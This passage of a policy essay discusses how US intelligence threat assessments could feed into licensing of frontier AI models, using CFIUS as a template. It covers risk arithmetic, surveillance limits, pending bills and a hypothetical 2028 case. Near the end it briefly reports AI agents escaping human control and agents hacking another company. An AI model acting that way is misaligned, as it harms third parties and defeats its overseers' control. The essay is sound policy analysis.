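Officials also face a different choice. The President can block the fund from buying the lens maker and leave other buyers free to bid. If officials refuse to let a developer release a model, everyone loses access, including the hospitals and banks that would use it to find flaws in their own systems. A finding that one hostile group wants the model would rarely justify a refusal by itself.

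Intelligence would be more useful if it linked a particular group to a capability the new model has that older ones lacked. For example, analysts might know that a foreign military unit had entered a power company's network but couldn't write the software to control its switches. If tests showed that the new model could write that software, officials would have a reason to delay the release or strengthen the model's safeguards. They could also warn the power company, which might solve the problem without restricting access to the model.

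Assessing a limited release would be somewhat like assessing a CFIUS transaction. If a developer offered a model to 50 named companies, analysts could check each one. But they would also need to know how well those companies protected their access. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use an AI model, and used it to attack other organizations for about three weeks.

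### A worked example

A simple sum shows how much intelligence could contribute to a decision:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × added chance of success due to the model × harm per success

The added chance is how much the model raises attackers' chance of success. If they succeed 5 percent of the time without the model and 8 percent with it, the added chance is 3 percentage points.

In this example, whose figures are invented, a developer wants to release a model that is good at finding flaws in water companies' software. A successful attack on a water company would cost $50 million, and officials have decided to refuse a license if the expected harm exceeds $100 million a year. Intelligence can narrow the estimate of how many attacks will be attempted each year, and tests of the model can narrow the estimate of how much it raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.

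| What officials have | Attempts per year | Added chance, in percentage points | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor intelligence, poor tests | 10 to 200 | 0.1 to 10 | $0.5 million to $1 billion |
| Good intelligence, poor tests | 40 to 60 | 0.1 to 10 | $2 million to $300 million |
| Poor intelligence, good tests | 10 to 200 | 2 to 3 | $10 million to $300 million |
| Good intelligence, good tests | 40 to 60 | 2 to 3 | $40 million to $90 million |

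Good intelligence greatly narrows the range of estimates for the number of attempts. But if the tests are poor, the expected harm could still be far below or far above the limit, so officials would not know whether to grant the license. If the tests are also good, even the highest estimate of expected harm is below $100 million, so officials could approve the release.

Without good tests, intelligence could decide whether to release the model only if the number of attempts were very low or very high. With fewer than 20 attempts a year, the expected harm would stay below the limit even if the model added 10 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success. With more than 2,000, it would exceed the limit even if the model added only 0.1 points. Between those numbers, better tests would help officials more than another month of intelligence work.

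It is realistic to assume that tests for biology will be poor. Anthropic says that evaluations of its 2025 models clearly showed the models could not give meaningful help to a skilled person doing dangerous research. It can't give the same assurance about current models, because the evidence is no longer certain. Laboratory tests also can't show whether anyone would use the model to make a weapon.

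The sum treats all attackers alike, though the model may help some much more than others. Suppose foreign intelligence services make 5 attempts a year, and the model adds only half a percentage point to their chance of success because they are already skilled. Amateurs make 200 attempts, and the model adds 3 points. At $50 million per success, the services account for about $1.3 million of the expected harm and the amateurs for $300 million. Even if a state's attack did ten times as much damage, the amateurs' share would be far larger. American agencies know most about the foreign services, so even excellent intelligence might mainly reduce uncertainty about the smaller part of the total. With biological weapons, states could account for the larger part, if they alone had the laboratories to use the model's advice.

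Releasing the model could also increase the number of attempted attacks. Someone who had never considered attacking a water company might try once the model made it look easy. Intelligence gathered before the release would cover only people who were already interested in attacking.

Estimates of when rivals will catch up also affect the calculation. If an equally capable foreign model will be free to download in four months, refusing the license would prevent only about four months of harm, or about $30 million of the $90 million expected each year. This assumes that attackers would find the foreign model just as easy to use. The calculation also leaves out the attacks that water companies could prevent by using the American model to fix their software, which the decision would have to take into account.

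### Limits on intelligence about Americans

Most leading developers and many of their users are American, so the law limits what agencies can find out about them. The main rules are in Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981. They protect "United States persons", who include citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls the company. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore US persons, as are their American customers.

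An agency may collect, keep or share information about a US person only under procedures that its head has issued and the Attorney General has approved. Each agency has its own procedures, which are often called the Attorney General's guidelines. They allow these activities for certain purposes, including foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. But agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of US persons.

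If the NSA intercepted a foreign spy abroad discussing an engineer at an American developer, it could generally keep the message and warn the FBI, but it could not read the emails of all the developer's engineers to see who might be tempted to sell secrets. The FBI has more freedom to investigate at home. Under 2008 guidelines, its agents can make limited inquiries without evidence of a crime, but they need a factual basis for a full investigation and normally a court order for a wiretap. They may not investigate an American solely to monitor constitutionally protected speech, which could include publishing research on how to bypass a model's safeguards.

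Analysts in a CFIUS case face these limits less often because they mainly study a foreign buyer. In an AI licensing case, the Director might have detailed reporting on hackers in Russia and almost none on Americans with the same plans. Officials could easily mistake that gap for evidence that Americans pose little threat.

Foreign users can also benefit from the protections if they appear to be American. Defense Department procedures issued in 2016, which cover the NSA, presume that a person in the United States is a US person unless specific information shows otherwise. Several of the foreign users in Anthropic's report connected through servers in the United States. An analyst who could see only the server might have to treat such a user as a US person until better information arrived.

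The guidelines also affect what a licensing body would receive. Agencies usually replace the name of an American person or company in a report with a general description, such as "a US company", unless the reader needs the name to understand the intelligence. Officials deciding on a license would need to know which developer a foreign service was trying to steal from, so they could probably get that name. They would have a weaker case for getting the names of the developer's customers.

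A President can amend the executive order without Congress, and the order gives nobody a right to sue an agency that violates it. The Constitution and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act would still apply, so a new order alone could not let the NSA wiretap every American who used a powerful model.

Executive Order 12333 doesn't apply to developers. They can examine how customers use their models, within the limits of privacy law and their own terms, and can often report serious misuse to the authorities. That makes them an important source on American users, but officials could not avoid the legal limits on their own searches by having developers search for them. If the government told a company which customers' conversations to read, a court might treat the company as the government's agent and apply the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

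## How could a threat assessment be built into AI licensing?

In a letter to colleagues working on AI legislation, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King suggested that the government could copy CFIUS to license AI models (U.S. Senate, 2024). They left out the Director's threat assessment. Under their proposal, a developer would need a license before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if the model was general-purpose or meant for a field such as cybersecurity or bioengineering. Officials would consider only whether the model had enough safeguards against helping someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The license might allow open release of a low-risk model but limit a riskier one to vetted customers.

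The senators listed four bodies that could issue the licenses: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, and an interagency committee "modeled on" CFIUS. They liked CFIUS as a way to coordinate agencies with different expertise. Their letter cited the intelligence community's 2023 threat assessment as evidence that AI could be dangerous but gave the intelligence agencies no defined role in licensing.

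### Later proposals

The bill that followed in December 2024, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), would have given a new office in the Commerce Department 90 days to review a model and the power to prohibit its release. The NSA was one of eight agencies that would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more, but the bill did not assign it to report on threats. The office would have had to explain any prohibition, and the developer could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce.

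The bill would also have required officials to establish a "baseline risk", meaning a person's ability to create a weapon or cyber threat without the model. Intelligence agencies could have helped with that, but the bill did not call for their help. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

Other bills focus on testing. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory Energy Department testing of models before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day (PolicyRisk, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*). The bill's text (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers models that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security or public health, so its scope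 is not limited to hacking.

Representative Jay Obernolte's June 2026 House draft would have licensed private auditors instead of models, and his office's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions no intelligence agency. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House, 2026), which he introduced in July, would go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also want the government to have the power to block unsafe models.

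CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* described a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A test can show that a model could help with an attack on that scale, but whether the attack is imminent also depends on whether anyone is preparing one, which intelligence agencies might know.

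The published accounts of these bills describe tests, audits and incident reports. In CFIUS reviews, the Director must report on threats by a deadline, but none of these accounts describes a similar duty to report on who might misuse a particular model. Section 709 of the Senate intelligence bill comes closer, but only for exports. A House bill from December 2025 would direct the Director to write a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence community's most authoritative kind of assessment, on Chinese AI systems. AIP's *China AI Threat Assessment Act of 2025* (2025) lists one cosponsor. The estimate could help officials judge how soon China will catch up, but it need not cover who wants to misuse an American model.

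Congress may return to the subject in 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says members of both parties support mandatory rules for frontier developers, but with a divided government it is uncertain what will pass or when.

### Four possible designs

If Congress wanted threat intelligence in licensing decisions, it could arrange this in at least four ways.

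| Design | Time added | Staff | Independence | Developer's chance to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment for each application | Up to 30 days | Most | Strong, if the law copies the CFIUS protections | Good, because there is a document to summarize |
| Standing assessment with a short supplement for each model | About 10 days | Moderate | Strongest, because analysts write most of it before anyone applies | Good, if the supplement has a tearline |
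| Analysts seated in the licensing body | Hours or days | Few | Weak | Poor, because much of the advice may be spoken |
| Classified threshold with no report on the case | None | Fewest | Depends on who sets the threshold | None about the threat |

A full assessment makes sense for an applicant with a foreign investor or partner, but for an ordinary public release, analysts would mostly repeat themselves. If three American developers applied in the same month, each assessment would describe the same Russian hackers and ransomware gangs. CFIUS's 12-month rule saves work on repeat buyers, but in AI licensing the attackers stay the same even when the applicant is new.

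A standing assessment would describe those attackers for all applications. It would resemble the NRC's design basis threat but include foreign governments, and analysts might revise it every six months. When a developer applied, analysts would add a few pages on whether the new model gave any known group a new ability. They would have less opportunity to tilt the result for or against a company, because most of the text would already exist.

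Placing analysts inside the licensing body would be quicker still, because an official with a question about pipeline hackers could ask them in person. But an analyst who spent a year working beside officials eager to approve models might start to share their outlook. And if the advice was never written down, Congress could not check it later.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants the government to license AI developers, advises against putting the regulator inside the Pentagon or the intelligence community. It says the rules protecting US persons would make it hard for the regulator to deal with American companies. Lending a few analysts to a civilian body would avoid most of this problem. The analysts would probably still have to follow their own agencies' procedures, so they couldn't simply take a developer's customer records back to the NSA.

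The classified threshold already exists in the executive order of June 2026. It costs little and adds no delay, because the NSA's director sets it in advance and testers only have to check whether a model crosses it. But the result is the same whether or not a hostile army is waiting to use the model. A developer can dispute the test score but can't respond to a concern about misuse if nobody has described that concern.

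The standing assessment looks best for most public releases because it is fast and still produces a document that someone can challenge. Full assessments would be worth the extra time for applicants with foreign ties and for models whose weights anyone could download. A developer can't recall downloaded weights, so a warning after the release would be of little use.

### Fitting an assessment into 30 days

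The White House order gives officials up to 30 days with a model, which is as long as the Director has to prepare an assessment for CFIUS. If both periods began on September 1, the assessment could arrive on October 1, just as the officials' access ended. They would have no time to read it, send the developer a summary or consider a reply, whereas CFIUS members have 14 days left after the Director's deadline.

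| Review period | Length | Left after a 30-day assessment | Left after a 10-day supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | None | 20 days |
| Warner bill | At least 21 days | None, and the assessment is 9 days late | 11 days |
| December 2024 bill | 90 days | 60 days | 80 days |

In practice, the schedule would be even tighter, because analysts need to know what the model can do before they can say who would want it. If government testers took the first 15 days, a 30-day assessment would not be ready until day 45.

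One option is to lengthen the window, but then everyone waits longer for the model. Another is to give the trusted partners the model on time and finish the assessment before the public release, which would work only if the partners kept their access secure. The standing assessment would use the remaining option, a shorter analysis that starts early and uses the developer's own test results.

### An application from start to finish

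Suppose Congress has adopted the standing assessment and given a licensing body 30 days to decide each case. A developer in Denver wants to release a model that is unusually good at writing software for industrial equipment. The standing assessment from January 2028 describes a foreign military unit that has broken into the networks of American gas pipeline companies but has no engineers who can program the valves.

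| Date in 2028 | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 | | The developer shares early test results and analysts start work |
| March 1 | 1 | The licensing body accepts the application |
| March 7 | 7 | The Director's office sends a draft supplement to the other agencies |
| March 10 | 10 | The licensing body gets the supplement and the developer gets a tearline |
| March 15 | 15 | The developer replies |
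| March 20 | 20 | Analysts amend the supplement |
| March 28 | 28 | The licensing body decides |
| June | | Analysts update the supplement |

The assessment formally begins when the application is accepted on March 1. By then the analysts have had the developer's results for a month, and those results show that the model can write working code for pipeline valves. In the draft they judge, with moderate confidence, that the military unit would likely try to use the model. The CIA disagrees because it thinks the unit would prefer a model it could run on its own computers, and the supplement records the disagreement. The supplement also lists a collection gap, since the agencies do not know whether the unit has already found another model that can do the job.

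The developer learns from the tearline that a foreign government's hackers want help with valve software and buy their accounts through resellers. The tearline does not name the country or explain how the agencies know this. The NSA might send it through an arrangement like the pilot program in section 701 of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) bill.

The developer searches the records of its previous model and finds 31 accounts from one reseller that were used to ask about valve controllers. It closes them and gives the details to the government. It also reports that the new model writes working valve code only when the user supplies the manufacturer's confidential manual, and government testers confirm this. The analysts had not known that the manual mattered. They check older reporting and find that the unit stole a copy the previous year, so they raise their confidence to high.

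The developer's reply therefore strengthens the case against an unrestricted release, but it also shows officials where to intervene. On March 28 they grant the license on the condition that only customers with a verified identity can use the model for valve software. The Director's analysts have taken no position on the license. The published decision gives the test results and the condition but does not mention the military unit.

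In June the agencies learn that the unit has switched to a free foreign model that writes valve code just as well. The identity check now mostly inconveniences honest engineers, so the licensing body drops it and warns the pipeline companies instead. If the unit had bypassed the check, officials could have tightened it, or might even have needed to suspend the model. WLRN reported that a bipartisan House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep a way to suspend their models.

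### How many cases would there be?

*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recounts that the government restricted three releases that month: Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Three releases a month would mean 36 license applications a year. If six developers each released a new frontier model every three or four months, there would be 18 to 24. A range of 20 to 40 a year seems reasonable, provided that developers can make small upgrades without a new license. If every upgrade needed one, the total might pass 100.

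CFIUS received 347 filings in 2025, so the number of AI cases looks manageable. But the cases would come in bunches, because companies tend to respond to a competitor's release with their own.

The staff needed would depend on the design. Suppose, with invented figures, that a full assessment takes six analysts 20 working days each, or 120 analyst-days. A supplement takes four analysts seven days, or 28 analyst-days, and keeping the standing assessment current takes 800 a year. For n applications:

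full assessments = 120n analyst-days

standing assessment with supplements = 800 + 28n analyst-days

An analyst who works 220 days a year could then handle the following workloads.

| Applications per year | Analysts for full assessments | Analysts for standing assessment and supplements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 | 16 | 7 |
| 90 | 49 | 15 |

The two designs need the same number of staff at about nine applications a year. Above that, the standing assessment needs fewer, and the difference grows if Congress sets the threshold low or makes developers apply for upgrades. These figures are averages, however, and three applications in one week would occupy 12 analysts even with supplements, so a team of seven would need to borrow people or miss a deadline.

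### Objections

Even ten days can matter to a developer whose competitor has just released a model, and a late supplement could hold up a harmless product. Analysts can limit the delay by working at the same time as the testers. The law could also require the licensing body to rely on the standing assessment if the supplement doesn't arrive. Officials might still hesitate to approve a model if a warning about it could arrive the next day. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have to persuade a judge to stop the model. That would protect developers from a slow agency, but the judge would face the same problem of secret evidence as in a CFIUS lawsuit.

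Classified reports could also make a civilian regulator more secretive. A biologist without a security clearance could not read the whole file, even if she knew more about the model's dangers than anyone else at the agency. Officials might get used to refusing licenses without explanation. Congress could reduce the secrecy by confining classified work to a small unit and requiring unclassified reasons for every refusal. But removing intelligence from the process would not guarantee openness, as the White House's unpublished review framework shows. A developer that received a tearline, the part of an intelligence report written for wider release, would know more about the government's concerns than Anthropic was told publicly in June.

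The worry about accidents is harder to answer. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports and others in asking Senate leaders for binding safety standards. Their letter relied on whistleblowers' accounts and incidents in which AI agents had escaped human control, and did not mention foreign adversaries. That summer, OpenAI's agents had hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, an attack that an assessment of foreign hackers would not have predicted.

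MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) made a similar criticism of the senators' plan. MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, said that an AI system could cause a catastrophe even when its users meant well. If the only report with a legal deadline were about spies and hackers, officials would probably spend too much of their time on them. The law could require a second report, due the same day, from independent evaluators on whether the model might act against its developer's intentions. The value of that report would depend on how good the evaluators' tests are.

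Officials could also use a secret assessment to punish a company they disliked or to help a favorite. After the June controls on Anthropic, members of Congress from both parties demanded to know their legal basis, Lau and colleagues reported, and the Commerce Department kept the right to "reevaluate" even after it lifted them. A classified warning would have made such an action harder to question. A standing assessment helps prevent such abuse because analysts write it without knowing which company will apply next. Congress could also send every supplement to the intelligence committees before the decision, so members could compare the treatment of similar models.

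These protections would be weaker if the Director also had a policy job, as Jay Clayton does. Trump said that Clayton's task force would coordinate the government's engagement with AI companies, according to KUNR. Under a licensing law, Clayton would assess the threat from a company's model while managing the administration's relations with that company. An AI law would need a broader ban on policy roles than CFIUS law has.

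Finally, the threat may change between assessments. According to The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, the United States and its closest intelligence partners warned in June 2026, three months after the intelligence community's annual threat assessment, that frontier models would be capable of large-scale cyberattacks within months. Even a six-month cycle would sometimes be too slow, so the assessment should be revised early after events such as a major attack or the release of a free model that matches the best American ones.

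Frequent revisions also require fresh intelligence. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications with the help of American companies, lapsed on June 12 after Congress failed to agree on renewing it. Lau and colleagues expected the surveillance to continue under existing certifications until March 2027, so The Bulwark was premature in writing that the lapse had deprived the agency of its most powerful tool. If Congress has not acted by then, analysts could have much less intelligence to include in each revision, however often the law required one.
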